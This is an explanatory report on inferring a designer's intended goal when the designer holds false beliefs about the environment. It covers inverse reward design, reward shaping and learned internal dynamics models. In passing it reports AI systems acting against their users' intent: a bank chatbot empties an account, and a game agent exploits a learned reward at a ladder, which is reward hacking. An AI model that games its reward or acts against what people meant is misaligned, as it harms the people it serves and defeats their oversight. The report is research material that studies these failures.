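# Inferring intended goals from a designer whose beliefs about the environment were wrong

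## The problem and the terms it needs

People who want an artificial agent to do something have to convey it through a signal, such as a reward function, an instruction, a demonstration or a rating. They choose the signal based on their beliefs about how the world works and what the agent can do in it. When those beliefs are false, a signal that makes sense to them can lead to a result they did not want. The agent then has to infer what they intended from the signal and from its own model of the environment, which may be more accurate than theirs.

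The problem belongs to AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people intend, and it also arises outside laboratory robotics. Sikes and Sreedharan (2026), in *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, describe a customer who asks a bank's chatbot to pay the rent. The customer expects a credit-card payment at the end of the month and assumes the chatbot knows this. Instead, the chatbot immediately empties the checking account and triggers overdraft fees. They argue that such misspecified goals often come from false beliefs about the system's current state and capabilities.

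In this report, the designer is the person whose goal the agent should serve and who supplies the signal, whether or not that person built anything. The believed model is what the designer believes about the environment and about what the agent can do. The true model is the environment as it is, or as the agent knows it when the agent is right.

### States, actions and rewards

Most of the work on this problem describes an environment as a Markov decision process. A state describes everything about the situation at one moment that matters for what happens next. An action is something the agent can do in a state. The dynamics, or transition function, T(s, a, s′), give the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. A reward function R(s, a) assigns a number to taking action a in state s. A policy is a rule that picks an action for every state, and an optimal policy collects the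 most reward over time.

The optimal policy depends on both the reward and the dynamics. A designer writing a reward function therefore has to predict what the agent will do and what will result, and bases both predictions on the dynamics they believe in. Here B(s, a, s′) denotes the believed dynamics and T the true ones. The stated reward is the function the designer writes down, and the intended goal is the outcome they wanted it to bring about. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed that an agent should treat the stated reward as an observation about what the designer wants, instead of following the ordinary practice of treating it as the definition.

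To use an observation as evidence, the agent needs some account of how people with different goals would choose. The usual one is noisy rationality, also called Boltzmann rationality: people choose better options more often, with probability growing exponentially in value. For a person with goal R choosing among options c,

P(c | R) = exp(β · V(c)) / Σ exp(β · V(c′))

where V(c) is the value, by the standard of R, of what follows from c, and the sum runs over all the options. The number β sets how reliable the person is. At β = 0 they choose at random. With two options worth 1 and 0, they take the better one 73% of the time at β = 1 and 95% of the time at β = 3. An observer can run this backwards by Bayes' rule: start with a probability for each candidate goal, multiply it by the chance that someone with that goal would have made the observed choice, and rescale.

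Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that one formula of this type covers demonstrations, comparisons, sentences and stated rewards, provided the observer can map each option to the robot behaviour it stands for. The formula is still the standard way to model people's choices when learning from human ratings, according to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026). Researchers usually treat β as a fixed measure of overall noise.

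Noise describes a false belief poorly, though, because it scatters mistakes around the better option, while someone with a false belief may pick the worse option nearly every time, taking it for the better one. To model that person, V(c) has to stand for what they *expect* to follow from c, computed with B. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) builds a method on the observation that actions which look bad in the real world may be close to optimal in the user's own model of it.

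Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, posed it as recovering a reward from observed optimal behaviour, and found that a large set of rewards fits any given policy. For example, a reward of zero everywhere fits every policy, since it makes every policy optimal. The method also needs an assumption about how reward leads to behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, write this assumption as a function from rewards to policies, which the algorithm inverts. The usual versions of this function depend on the environment's dynamics, so an observer who uses T for a person who believes B inverts the wrong function. By their analysis, even very mild errors in the function can produce very large errors in the inferred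 reward.

### Two switches

*Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) gives an example small enough to work through by hand. An agent can press one of two switches. One leads to a safe end state and the other to an unsafe one, but the human supervisor has mistaken each switch for the other.

Suppose the safe state is an open door and the unsafe state is a sounding alarm. The designer wants the door open and the alarm silent. They believe the left switch opens the door and the right switch sounds the alarm, so they write a reward of 1 for pressing left and 0 for pressing right. In fact, the left switch sounds the alarm and the right switch opens the door.

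The reward here attaches to the press, and the whole difficulty depends on that. Had the designer attached it to the open door, an agent that knew the wiring could have maximised the reward as written and pressed right, whatever the designer believed. But designers do not reliably write rewards that way. Mechergui and Sreedharan point out that people put their strategies for reaching a goal into the reward along with the goal itself, and a strategy carries the believed dynamics with it. (They also draw a theorem from the switches, about when no single reward can serve in both models.)

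Suppose the agent knows both the true wiring and what the designer believes about it. It can choose among four policies. "Policy" here has the looser sense of a standing procedure for turning a signal into an act.

| Policy | Reads the reward by | Goal it infers | Acts by | Presses | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literal maximisation | no inference | none | stated reward | left | alarm |
| Assumed knowledge | true model | alarm | true model | left | alarm |
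| Shared error | believed model | door | believed model | left | alarm |
| Translation | believed model | door | true model | right | door |

Under literal maximisation, the agent presses left because left gives a reward of 1 and right gives 0. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this kind of agent as the baseline for their own method.

Assumed knowledge does no better, though it looks more sophisticated. The agent assumes the designer knows the wiring and infers which goal would lead them to reward a left press. Suppose it initially considers two goals equally likely, the open door and the sounding alarm, each worth 1 if reached and 0 if not, with β = 3. A designer who knew the wiring would reward the left press 5% of the time if they wanted the door and 95% of the time if they wanted the alarm. The agent therefore concludes with 95% confidence that the designer wants the alarm, and sounds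 it.

Common sense about doors and alarms gives the agent only limited help. An agent that began 90% sure that the door was the goal would be only 31% sure after seeing the stated reward. To still favor the door, it would need to begin more than about 95% sure, and it would then dismiss the reward as a fluke and press right. If the agent received a second signal chosen under the same false belief and counted it as independent evidence, that threshold would rise to 99.8%, so more data from this designer would push the agent further toward the wrong goal.

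The pattern also appears in less artificial settings. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, consider a person who wants a robot to reach a treasure on a grid. The person wrongly believes that a robot leaving by the left edge will reappear on the right, and so prefers to see it go left. An observer who knows that the grid has edges, and assumes the person knows it too, infers a large reward at the left edge, although the person wants nothing there. Reddy and colleagues likewise report that standard inverse reinforcement learning recovers the wrong rewards from people with mistaken internal models.

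The shared-error agent infers the goal correctly. It asks what a designer who believed in the reversed wiring would want, and the same arithmetic now gives 95% for the door. But it also plans in the believed model, where the left switch opens the door, so it presses that switch and sets off the alarm. A line of research comes close to this policy. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2018) defines a plan as explicable when its cost in the human's model is about as low as that of the best plan in the same model. Pressing the left switch fully meets this definition, and the designer would see exactly what they expected until the alarm went off. Doing what the designer expects is valuable when surprises are dangerous or the agent has reason to doubt its own knowledge of the wiring, but it has little value when the wiring is known and the expected action sets off an alarm.

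Translation interprets the reward using the designer's beliefs, then plans using the true environment. Reddy and colleagues call their version internal-to-real dynamics transfer. It uses the person's internal model to infer which state they are trying to reach next, then takes whatever action reaches that state in reality. For example, under B, a reward for pressing left means that the designer wants the door open. Under T, the right switch opens the door, so the agent should press right. *Goal Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2023) explicitly accepts that the agent should achieve the outcome the user expected through behaviour that may look nothing like what the user expected.

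The one agent that opens the door earns a stated reward of 0, the lowest score available, while the three that sound the alarm earn 1. Ranking the agents by total reward would therefore reverse the correct order. Translation can be no better than the agent's knowledge of what the designer believes, and the example assumes the agent has that knowledge.

### Three questions

The assumed-knowledge agent misreads the signal, while the shared-error agent reads it correctly but fails when acting on it. A method can do well at reading the signal and badly at acting on it, or the reverse. Acting also includes more than choosing a switch. An agent that has worked out both the goal and the mistake could ask the designer to confirm, explain the wiring before touching anything, or decline to act.

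In the switch example, the designer would want the door open whichever switch opened it, but a designer's wish can itself depend on a false belief. Suppose they want the door open because they believe a courier is waiting outside, when the corridor is in fact empty. An agent that interprets the signal perfectly and presses the right switch then does something the designer would not have requested had they known. The intended goal could be the open door, the parcel, or whatever the designer would ask for after checking the corridor. Better inference about the designer's beliefs does not settle which of these it is, so someone has to decide what the agent should count as the goal.

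### False beliefs and slips

The designer in the example is wrong about the dynamics, that is, about what an action does, and this kind of error recurs every time the action comes up. Reddy and colleagues note that people tend to ignore or underestimate inertia when they judge how objects move. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong and colleagues (2022) simulate another such error, with demonstrators who badly underestimate the randomness of a grid world where the agent has a 30% chance of moving in a different direction.

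A person can also understand how things work but be wrong about their current state. *MindHelper* (2026), a set of tasks for robot helpers, includes a man named David who cannot find an apple that is in the refrigerator because he believes it is somewhere else. He understands how refrigerators work, and looking inside would correct his belief.

A designer can also have false beliefs about what the agent can do. For example, a user's instructions might require a household robot to climb a ladder that it can't climb. In *Goal Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan combine the agent's abilities and the effects of its actions in a single action model, and treat beliefs about the starting state separately. This is mathematically tidy, but in practice a mistake about abilities raises a problem that the switches example doesn't, because the agent may have no way to achieve the goal.

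The boundaries between these kinds of error depend somewhat on how the model is set up. If the state includes the wiring behind the switches, the designer's error about dynamics becomes an error about the current state. In either case, the agent needs to know how far the error spreads and what would correct it.

A slip in writing the reward is a different kind of failure. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler et al., 2019) describes a code change that flipped the sign of the reward for a language model being trained on human ratings. The same bug flipped the sign of the penalty that kept the text close to natural language, so the output stayed fluent while training pushed the model toward whatever people rated worst. The instructions told raters to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, and the model soon wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep and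 noticed only when training had finished. The failure occurred because the code did not contain the reward they had meant to write, not because they held a false belief about how the raters or the model would behave.

Showing the designer the line they wrote will usually distinguish a slip from a false belief, because a designer who made a slip will correct it and one with a false belief will confirm it. *Expectation Alignment* sets bugs in reward code aside for separate treatment. In the switch example, a designer who knows the wiring but types "left" for "right" states the same reward as one who has the wiring backwards, and the agent should press the right switch for both. But it should interpret their next rewards differently, since the first designer's will probably mean what it appears to mean in the true model, whereas the second designer will reverse the switches again. Asking "Did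 you mean the left switch?" catches the typing error, but the confused designer will sincerely answer yes. Asking "Do you want the door open?" reveals the intended goal in both cases.

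## A robot that meets terrain its designer did not foresee

The designer of the two switches was wrong about something in plain view, but a designer can also fail to consider something the robot will later meet. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use such a case to motivate inverse reward design. Alice, an engineer, wants a robot to drive quickly to a target. She expects it to meet only grass and dirt, so she writes a reward for reaching the target and staying off the grass. The robot is later used somewhere that also has lava. Alice's reward has no penalty for lava because she never thought of it, so a robot that maximises the reward as written may drive straight into it.

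In a world without lava, a reward that penalises lava heavily leads to the same driving as one that ignores it, so Alice's leaving out the penalty is not evidence that she doesn't mind lava. A robot that knows which world she wrote the reward for can infer her preferences about grass from it, but not her preferences about lava.

### From the stated reward to the intended one

The calculation starts from a world model M̃, which contains the states, actions and dynamics of the environment the designer was writing for. Every path ξ through it has a list of features φ(ξ), such as the number of steps on grass. A reward is a matching list of weights w, and a path's total reward is wᵀφ(ξ), the sum of each feature times its weight. Alice knows her true weights w* only implicitly, and she writes down stated weights w̃.

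To choose w̃, she has to predict what the robot will do with them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume she expects it to be approximately optimal, taking paths that score better under w̃ exponentially more often. Averaging the features of those paths gives φ̃, a summary of the behaviour that w̃ produces in M̃. Alice judges this behaviour by her true weights, and the better it looks to her, the more likely she is to write that reward:

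P(w̃ | w*, M̃) ∝ exp(β · w*ᵀφ̃)

This is noisy rationality again, with the rewards she could have written as the options. Bayes' rule turns it into a probability for each candidate w, given what she wrote:

P(w | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w) · exp(β · wᵀφ̃) / Z(w)

Z(w) = ∫ exp(β · wᵀφ̃′) dw̃′

P(w) is the robot's initial probability for w. The integral runs over every reward w̃′ Alice could have written, and φ̃′ stands for the features each would have produced. Without Z(w), weights that scored all behaviour highly would seem to explain any stated reward. Dividing by Z(w) means that a candidate w gains support only if Alice's reward scores better under w than the alternatives would have.

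No path in M̃ touches lava, so the lava weight is multiplied by zero in the numerator and in every term of Z(w), and it drops out of the formula. The robot's beliefs about lava therefore stay the same, provided its initial probabilities did not link lava to some other terrain.

Z(w) is hard to compute because each term requires finding how the robot would behave under a different reward. One approximation samples a limited number of alternative rewards and plans for each. Another replaces the integral over rewards with an integral over paths, Z(w) = (∫ exp(wᵀφ(ξ)) dξ)^β, which turns the problem into ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. The robot computes how it would behave in M̃ under the stated reward, treats that behaviour as β observed demonstrations, and infers the weights from them. The stated reward is then used only to describe good behaviour in M̃.

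The robot still has to act on what it has inferred. If it maximised expected reward, it would in effect be planning with the average of the candidate weights, and its uncertainty about lava would make no difference. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead draw a sample of weights w₁, w₂, … from the posterior and choose the path with the best worst case:

ξ* = argmax over ξ of min over i of wᵢᵀφ(ξ)

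Some of the sampled weights give lava a very low reward, so the robot goes round it. The rule needs a reference point, though, because rewards have no natural zero. If the features are coded so that one option is all zeros, that option scores 0 under every candidate set of weights and beats any option that scores below 0 under even one of them. In the researchers' comparison, measuring features against the average behaviour in training worked best. Taking the worst case separately at each step was also more robust than taking it once for a whole path, probably because the whole-path version needs a single sampled candidate to give every terrain a low score. The researchers acknowledge that a robot this cautious also avoids unfamiliar things that are good, such as a giant pot of gold.

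### Lavaland

The researchers tested the method in Lavaland, a grid world made up of four kinds of terrain, which are target, grass, dirt and lava. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. They measured the share of runs in which the robot entered a lava cell. They supplied the stated rewards themselves, so the experiments involved no human designer.

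In two simple versions, the robot had indicators of terrain type. In one, lava appeared at test time with its own indicator. In the other, the robot had two sensors that always agreed in training, but at test time one classified lava as the target and the other classified it as grass. A robot that took the stated reward literally could head for the lava if the reward relied on the sensor that classified it as the target. A robot using inverse reward design allowed for the possibility that Alice could have put the weight on either sensor, since both would have produced the same driving in training. It therefore went to a target on which the sensors agreed.

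Two harder versions replaced the indicators with noisy 50-number readings of each terrain, and nothing in the readings explicitly identified lava. The intended values were 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. The researchers turned these values into a stated reward either by fitting a linear function to 1,000 example readings or by training a classifier to sort readings into dirt, grass and target.

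Inverse reward design reduced lava entries in the simple versions. It did about as well when the reward was fitted to raw readings, but every method struggled with the classifier. The classifier had only three terrain labels, so it had to give lava one of them, and there was a fair chance that it would label at least one lava cell as the target. It therefore discarded much of the evidence that the terrain was new before the robot reasoned about Alice's intentions.

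### Which world did the designer have in mind?

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define M̃ as the world in which the designer *believes* the robot will operate, so the formula already has a place for her beliefs. But their robot receives M̃ as a given, and in Lavaland it is simply the training map. They also assume that the stated reward works well in M̃, apart from random error, and they leave systematic mistakes by the designer to future work. (A further assumption is that one set of true weights is right in both environments, which Mechergui and Sreedharan's theorem about the switches shows can fail.)

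Using the real training environment as M̃ is safe only if the designer understood it correctly. Suppose Alice wants a robot to take a parcel across a river at a training site with a bridge and a ford. The robot would arrive early by the ford and late by the bridge. Alice wrongly believes the ford is too deep to drive through, so she thinks the bridge is the only route. She can attach a bonus to either crossing, and she chooses the bridge.

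The robot considers two goals that Alice may have. The first is just to have the parcel delivered, with early delivery worth 2, late delivery 1 and no delivery 0. The second is to have the parcel delivered and the robot stay dry, which uses the same values but subtracts 2 if the robot gets wet. The robot initially gives the second goal a probability of 20%.

| Goal | Bridge | Ford as it is | Ford as Alice believes it to be |
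|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Delivery and staying dry | 1 | 0 | −2 |

With β = 3 and the real site as M̃, a designer who knew about the shallow ford would put the bonus on the bridge 5% of the time if she wanted only delivery, and 95% of the time if she wanted the robot to stay dry. The robot's probability for the dry goal therefore rises from 20% to 83%. If the robot uses Alice's picture of the site instead, she would choose the bridge bonus 95% of the time for delivery and nearly 100% of the time for keeping the robot dry, so the probability rises only to 21%.

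The two readings lead to different actions once the robot knows the ford is passable. Under the second reading, it should expect a value of 1.58 from the ford and 1 from the bridge, so it should take the ford. Under the first, it expects only 0.33 from the ford, so it will continue to use the bridge to keep its wheels dry, even though the designer never cared about that. A robot that plans for the worst case would use the bridge under both readings, because neither rules out the dry goal, and this makes the wrong inference harder to spot.

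Testing would not correct Alice's mistake either, because with her bonus in place the robot crosses the bridge and delivers the parcel, just as she expected. The lava case would go wrong in the same way if the training site had a patch of lava that Alice had overlooked. A robot that assumed she knew about the patch would conclude that she didn't care about lava, because she hadn't mentioned it.

Two extensions change how the robot collects evidence. In *Active Inverse Reward Design*, by Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018), the robot asks the designer to choose between rewards. In their example, Alice wants cheap flights but would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid flying overnight. She adjusts her reward until the assistant picks the right flight in training, a $7 nonstop, and never notices that she left out overnight flights. The assistant then offers her two rewards that both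 ignore layovers, one of which would pick a $6 overnight flight and the other an $8 daytime flight. Neither flight is the best available, but her choice reveals the missing preference. The robot picks the question it expects to be most informative. In simulation, as few as five answers gave better results in new environments than ordinary inverse reward design, even when the questions were random and offered few options. But the simulated users answered according to the same noisy model that the robot used to interpret them, so the experiments did not test what happens when a user misjudges what a reward would make the robot do. Showing users that behavior, which Mindermann and colleagues think feasible for small sets of options, would help.

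In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) let designers write a separate reward for each training environment. The robot multiplies the likelihoods to infer one common reward. In studies with 30 people on grid worlds and 60 on a simulated robot arm, this took 51.4% less time on average than writing a single reward for all the environments, and the inferred reward lost 69.8% less value in new environments. The participants saw the path they were supposed to produce, so they had little room for false beliefs about it. Multiplying the likelihoods treats errors in different environments as independent. If Alice carried a false belief from river to river, a robot that misread her would therefore become surer of the wrong goal with each new reward, as with the switches.

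### What survives a change of dynamics

The bridge bonus encodes a strategy, and it is a good strategy only if the bridge is the only route. Some additions to a reward are harmless whatever the routes turn out to be. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified them while studying reward shaping, the practice of adding extra rewards to guide a learning agent. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number, called a potential, to each state, and add to every move from s to s′ the reward

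F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor, the rate at which later rewards count for less. The optimal policies stay exactly the same. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse: any other addition, apart from rescaling the whole reward, may make the agent's best policy a bad one unless one knows more about the environment.

Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) give the proof. If Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, adding F changes it to Q(s, a) − Φ(s). Φ(s) is the same for every action available in s, so the best action remains the best. This holds for any transition probabilities, so a designer who bases Φ on false beliefs about the environment may slow the agent's learning but cannot change which actions are optimal.

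Klassen illustrates the alternative with a bicycle that loses 1 point for each step and gains 100 at its goal. If every step towards the goal also earns a bonus of 3, a step forward and a step back gain 1 point in total, so the bicycle scores more by riding back and forth forever than by reaching the goal. If the bonus is instead the change in a potential that rises by 3 with each step towards the goal, a step back loses the 3 points that the step forward earned.

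The same comparison shows how two ways of encouraging the robot to use the bridge differ. Suppose Alice rewards early delivery with 2 and late delivery with 1, then adds 3 for crossing the bridge. The bridge earns 4 and the ford 2, so even a robot with full information about the ford takes the bridge. If she instead gives the bridge a potential of 3 and everywhere else 0 (with no discounting), the robot gains 3 as it drives onto the bridge and loses 3 as it drives off. The bridge then earns 1 and the ford 2, so the robot takes the ford. If the world were as Alice believes, the robot would deliver by the bridge either way, so she has no obvious reason to prefer the potential, which is safer.

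The protection depends on calculating F from the state the agent actually reaches. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) considers a reward that depends only on the state and action and already includes the potential of the *expected* next state. When the dynamics change, the action leads to a different state but still earns the old credit, so the shaping can change which policy is optimal. The reward for pressing the left switch has the same weakness.

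Fu and colleagues propose learning rewards that depend only on states. They prove that such a reward stays correct under any dynamics if it reproduces the demonstrator's relative preferences among actions, the true reward also depends only on states, and the dynamics meet a technical condition. In one experiment, they learned a reward from an agent that went round a wall on the left, then moved the wall so that the agent had to go right. Only agents trained on the state-only reward reached the goal consistently, while those trained on rewards that also depended on actions kept taking the blocked path. In another experiment, they disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged robot. Training on the state-only reward gave a score of 130, compared with 316 for training on the true reward and −59 for reusing the original policy.

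Advising designers to put rewards on states is still not enough. Alice's bonus is attached to a state, being on the bridge, but it misleads the robot. The theorem does not cover this bonus because it leads to the right route in her believed model without reproducing her preferences among all the actions.

Better inference does not guarantee a solution either. According to *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), no standard model of behaviour can guarantee a learned reward that gives the right optimal policies under arbitrary new dynamics, even if the model describes the demonstrator correctly. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that, for some kinds of data, the learned reward can take any value for the states and actions where the old and new dynamics differ. If the old dynamics are the designer's beliefs and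 the new ones are the truth, such data constrain the reward least where the designer is mistaken. Fu and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the reward depends only on the state, but the data cannot establish that assumption.

### People write the means into the reward

The textbook advice is to reward the outcome a designer wants, not the steps for reaching it. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, watched 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, most of them graduate students, write rewards for a small grid world. The agent had to spend as many steps as possible not hungry, but it could eat only when it was not thirsty, and the food and water were in different corners. A reward for being not hungry was enough for any of the available algorithms to learn the task, but 97% of participants also rewarded or penalized other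 things, such as thirst.

For 53% of participants, the finished reward failed to express the task in at least some layouts. When food and water were in adjacent corners, 83% of the rewards produced the right behaviour, but only 47% did when the two were in opposite corners. Booth and colleagues take this as support for inverse reward design. A reward that works in an easy layout but fails in a harder one fits the method's assumptions well, but the 17% that failed even with food and water in adjacent corners fit them less well.

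The interviews suggest a reason. Most participants (83%) chose numbers by ranking how good each state was, and only 30% mentioned that the agent would add rewards up over time. One participant judged it best to be neither hungry nor thirsty and worst to be both, and gave 0.3 per step for being hungry but not thirsty. The best policy under that reward is to stand at the water and drink forever. This participant could see the grid but misjudged how the agent would use the numbers. Inverse reward design assumes that designers predict this correctly, so it would infer the wrong goal from the reward even with the right M̃. The same numbers put being neither hungry nor thirsty first if they are interpreted as a ranking of states.

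Even a small intermediate reward can do serious damage. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) studies an environment with three states. The agent is usually in a common state with reward 0, which it can leave only with a small probability ε at each step. It then enters an instrumental state with reward −1, where it may stay or move on to the terminal goal. The goal gives a large reward M and sends the agent back to the common state. The best policy always moves on from the instrumental state to the goal, and with M = 100 and ε = 0.01 it averages a reward of 0.97 per step.

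Suppose the stated reward gives 5 to the instrumental state, one twentieth of the goal's reward. Under the stated reward, staying there gives 5 per step, while continuing round the loop gives about 1.03. The agent therefore stays, and its true average reward is −1, the worst possible. The general theorem concerns stated rewards that mix the true reward with each state's value, meaning the future reward an optimal agent can expect from that state. However small the share of value in the mixture, there are environments of this kind, with M large enough and ε small enough, in which the agent stays in the instrumental state for ever.

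An environment is vulnerable when the agent cannot often revisit the rewarding state and can easily stay in a state that leads there but has low reward itself. Marklund and colleagues find both conditions in the game Montezuma's Revenge. An agent trained on a reward learned from human feedback climbed towards a key but stopped at the top of a ladder, where it kept collecting the learned reward for being about to reach the key.

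*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) uses a different model, in which the stated reward is independent of the true environment once the designer's true reward is fixed. This simplifies the mathematics but leaves out bonuses like Alice's, which depend on the river she was looking at.

The three-state theorem does not require the designer to have a false belief. In its setup, the values mixed into the reward are correct, and the instrumental state does lead to the goal. A designer who is wrong about the dynamics adds the value that a state would have if their model were right, and so may reward a state that does not lead to the goal. For example, if the bridge were closed at the far end, Alice's bonus would still draw the robot onto it.

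## Game players with wrong ideas about the physics

Inverse reward design assumes that the world the designer had in mind is known. Reddy and colleagues infer it from behaviour. They observe a person performing tasks with known goals and work out which beliefs about the dynamics would make the person's actions sensible. They then use those beliefs to interpret the person's actions when the goal is unknown. They learn from button presses rather than a written reward, but a robot that had learned Alice's beliefs about the river in this way could have used them as M̃.

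Alice's example also shows why the observer has to know the goals at the start. Suppose the robot watches her take the bridge every time she steers a vehicle to the far bank. She may think the ford is too deep, or she may want to keep the vehicle dry. If the robot knows that someone told her to get across as fast as possible and that she cares about nothing else, only the first explanation is left.

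### Fitting beliefs to button presses

The usual way to learn dynamics is to record each state, the action taken and the state that followed, then fit a model that predicts the next state from the current state and action. This model approximates the true dynamics because it is fitted to what actually happened. The person's expectations about what would happen aren't recorded and can only be inferred from the actions they chose.

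Reddy and colleagues link expectations to actions through three equations:

P(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(Q(s, a′))

Q(s, a) = Σ B(s, a, s′) · [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s, a))

The first is noisy rationality, with β absorbed into the scale of the rewards. The second, the soft Bellman equation, defines the value of an action as its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, averaged over the states the person thinks might follow. It is "soft" because V(s) combines the values of all the actions instead of taking the highest one. With two actions worth 3 and 0, V(s) is 3.05, while the ordinary Bellman equation would give 3.

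Economists derived the same equations from a different assumption. They assume that people always take the best option but weigh factors the observer can't see, so their choices only look random (Rawat and Rust, 2026, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*).

Standard inverse reinforcement learning puts the true dynamics T into the second equation and solves for R, whereas Reddy and colleagues fix R and solve for B. In a small example, a player starts in the middle of three cells and has two buttons. Button A moves the player left and button B moves the player right, but the player believes the opposite. The task pays 3 for reaching the right-hand cell and ends after one move. The player therefore values A at 3 and B at 0, and presses A 95% of the time. Someone who knew the true wiring would press A 5% of the time. If an observer sees nineteen presses of A and one of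 B, that record is e⁵⁴ (more than 10²³) times as probable if the player believes in the reversed wiring as it is if the player knows the true wiring.

In a larger environment the observer can't compare candidate beliefs one by one, so Reddy and colleagues describe B by a set of adjustable parameters. Each task i has its own reward and therefore its own function Qᵢ, but all the tasks share one B. Their method, inverse soft Q-learning, looks for the parameters that make the observed actions most probable, while requiring every Qᵢ to satisfy the soft Bellman equation for its own reward and the shared B. Without that requirement, the observer could fit Qᵢ to the button presses perfectly and learn nothing about B.

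It is hard to enforce the condition exactly, so they use the penalty method, which turns a strict requirement into a cost. The error in the equation is

δᵢ(s, a) = Qᵢ(s, a) − Σ B(s, a, s′) · [Rᵢ(s, a, s′) + γVᵢ(s′)]

and the algorithm minimises

−Σ log Pᵢ(a | s) + (ρ/2) · Σ δᵢ(s, a)²

The first sum runs over the observed actions and the second over all tasks, states and actions. The constant ρ sets the penalty for violating the condition. If it is too low, Qᵢ can fit the presses without satisfying the condition that ties it to B. When states are continuous, the second sum becomes an integral that can't be computed, so the researchers check the condition only at states and actions sampled from random play. They also assume that the person expects each action to have a single definite outcome.

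### Why one task is not enough

If the observer sees only one task, no button press can rule out that the player believes every action leads to the best possible next state, because every action is optimal under that belief. Inferring rewards has the same problem, since a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal.

With noisy choice, this extreme model predicts that the player in the three cells will press A and B equally often, and nineteen presses out of twenty are evidence against that. A milder version, in which the player believes that A moves right and B does nothing, still fits the presses. Staying put and moving left both give a reward of 0, so this belief predicts exactly the same presses as the reversed wiring, however long the observer watches.

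A second task can distinguish these two beliefs. If the left-hand cell now has a reward of 3, a player who believes in the reversed wiring will press B 95% of the time, while one who thinks B does nothing has no reason to prefer either button. Collecting demonstrations on several tasks is the first of two remedies Reddy and colleagues use.

The other is a prior that ties the believed dynamics to the real ones. It assumes that a person who presses one button expects the effect of some button that exists:

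B(s, a, s′) = Σ T(s, a′, s′) · f(a′ | s, a)

Here f(a′ | s, a) is the probability that someone who presses a in state s means a′, the action they would have taken had they known the real dynamics. The algorithm then learns f instead of B. In the three cells, no real button leaves the player in place, so this prior rules out the belief that B does nothing, and one task is enough. But the prior also rules out any belief that no real action could make true, so it could not represent a player who thinks a moving object stops the moment they release the key.

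### From the expected state to the real action

Once the system has learned B, it can use internal-to-real dynamics transfer, the rule behind the translation policy, to help with a task whose goal it doesn't know. For a press aʰ in state s, it compares the next states the person expected with those each real action would produce, and chooses

a = argmin over a of KL( B(s, aʰ, ·) ‖ T(s, a, ·) )

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure that is zero when two probability distributions match and grows as they differ.

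Suppose the floor of the three cells is slippery, so that button B really moves the player right 90% of the time and left 10% of the time, and button A does the reverse. The player presses A. According to the learned beliefs, they expect to end up on the right with a probability of 80% and on the left with 20%. The system compares this with what each real button would do:

Button B: 0.8 · ln(0.8/0.9) + 0.2 · ln(0.2/0.1) = 0.04

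Button A: 0.8 · ln(0.8/0.1) + 0.2 · ln(0.2/0.9) = 1.36

It therefore carries out B. The calculation uses no reward. But the rule works only if the real dynamics can produce what the person expects. If an action can never produce a state that the person thinks possible, its divergence is infinite, and a practical system then needs a way to judge outcomes that are close to what the person expects.

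The rule also translates only single steps, not goals. If Alice steered towards the bridge, the system would infer that she expected to be on it and would take her there. It would have no reason to suggest the ford, because she never tried to enter it. To use the ford, a robot has to infer what she wanted at the far bank and then plan its own route.

### Simulated players

The first tests used simulated users whose beliefs the researchers had set and could check. One environment was a 7-by-7 grid with four buttons, where any of the 49 cells could be the target. One user had the buttons mixed up in the same way everywhere. For another, the mix-up varied by location, so that "left" might move them down in the top half of the grid and right in the bottom half. The algorithm received 1,000 demonstrations for each training task.

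It predicted the users' expectations accurately, especially when the mix-up was the same everywhere, and it became more accurate with more tasks. The prior on intended actions helped when the mix-up was uniform but had mixed effects when it varied.

In the second environment, a user pushed a point across a square with four arrow keys. The keys controlled acceleration, but the user believed that they controlled velocity and that there was no inertia. The user therefore expected a single tap to the right, from rest, to move the point by 0.01 and no further. The tap actually makes the point drift by 0.01 at every step until an opposite tap cancels the motion. Without assistance, the user swung back and forth around the target or left the square. The algorithm correctly learned the user's beliefs, including the belief that there was no inertia, and with its help the user tended to go straight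 to the target.

In a third experiment, Reddy and colleagues returned to the grid to recover whole goals. They gave a standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm either the true dynamics or the beliefs their method had learned. They then trained a policy on each inferred reward and measured how much true reward it collected. Only the version with the learned beliefs recovered the right rewards. More data would not have fixed the version with the true dynamics. Marklund and Van Roy show, for a related model of human choice, that even with unlimited data such a learner infers a reward whose best policy is the one that would be optimal if the person's beliefs were true.

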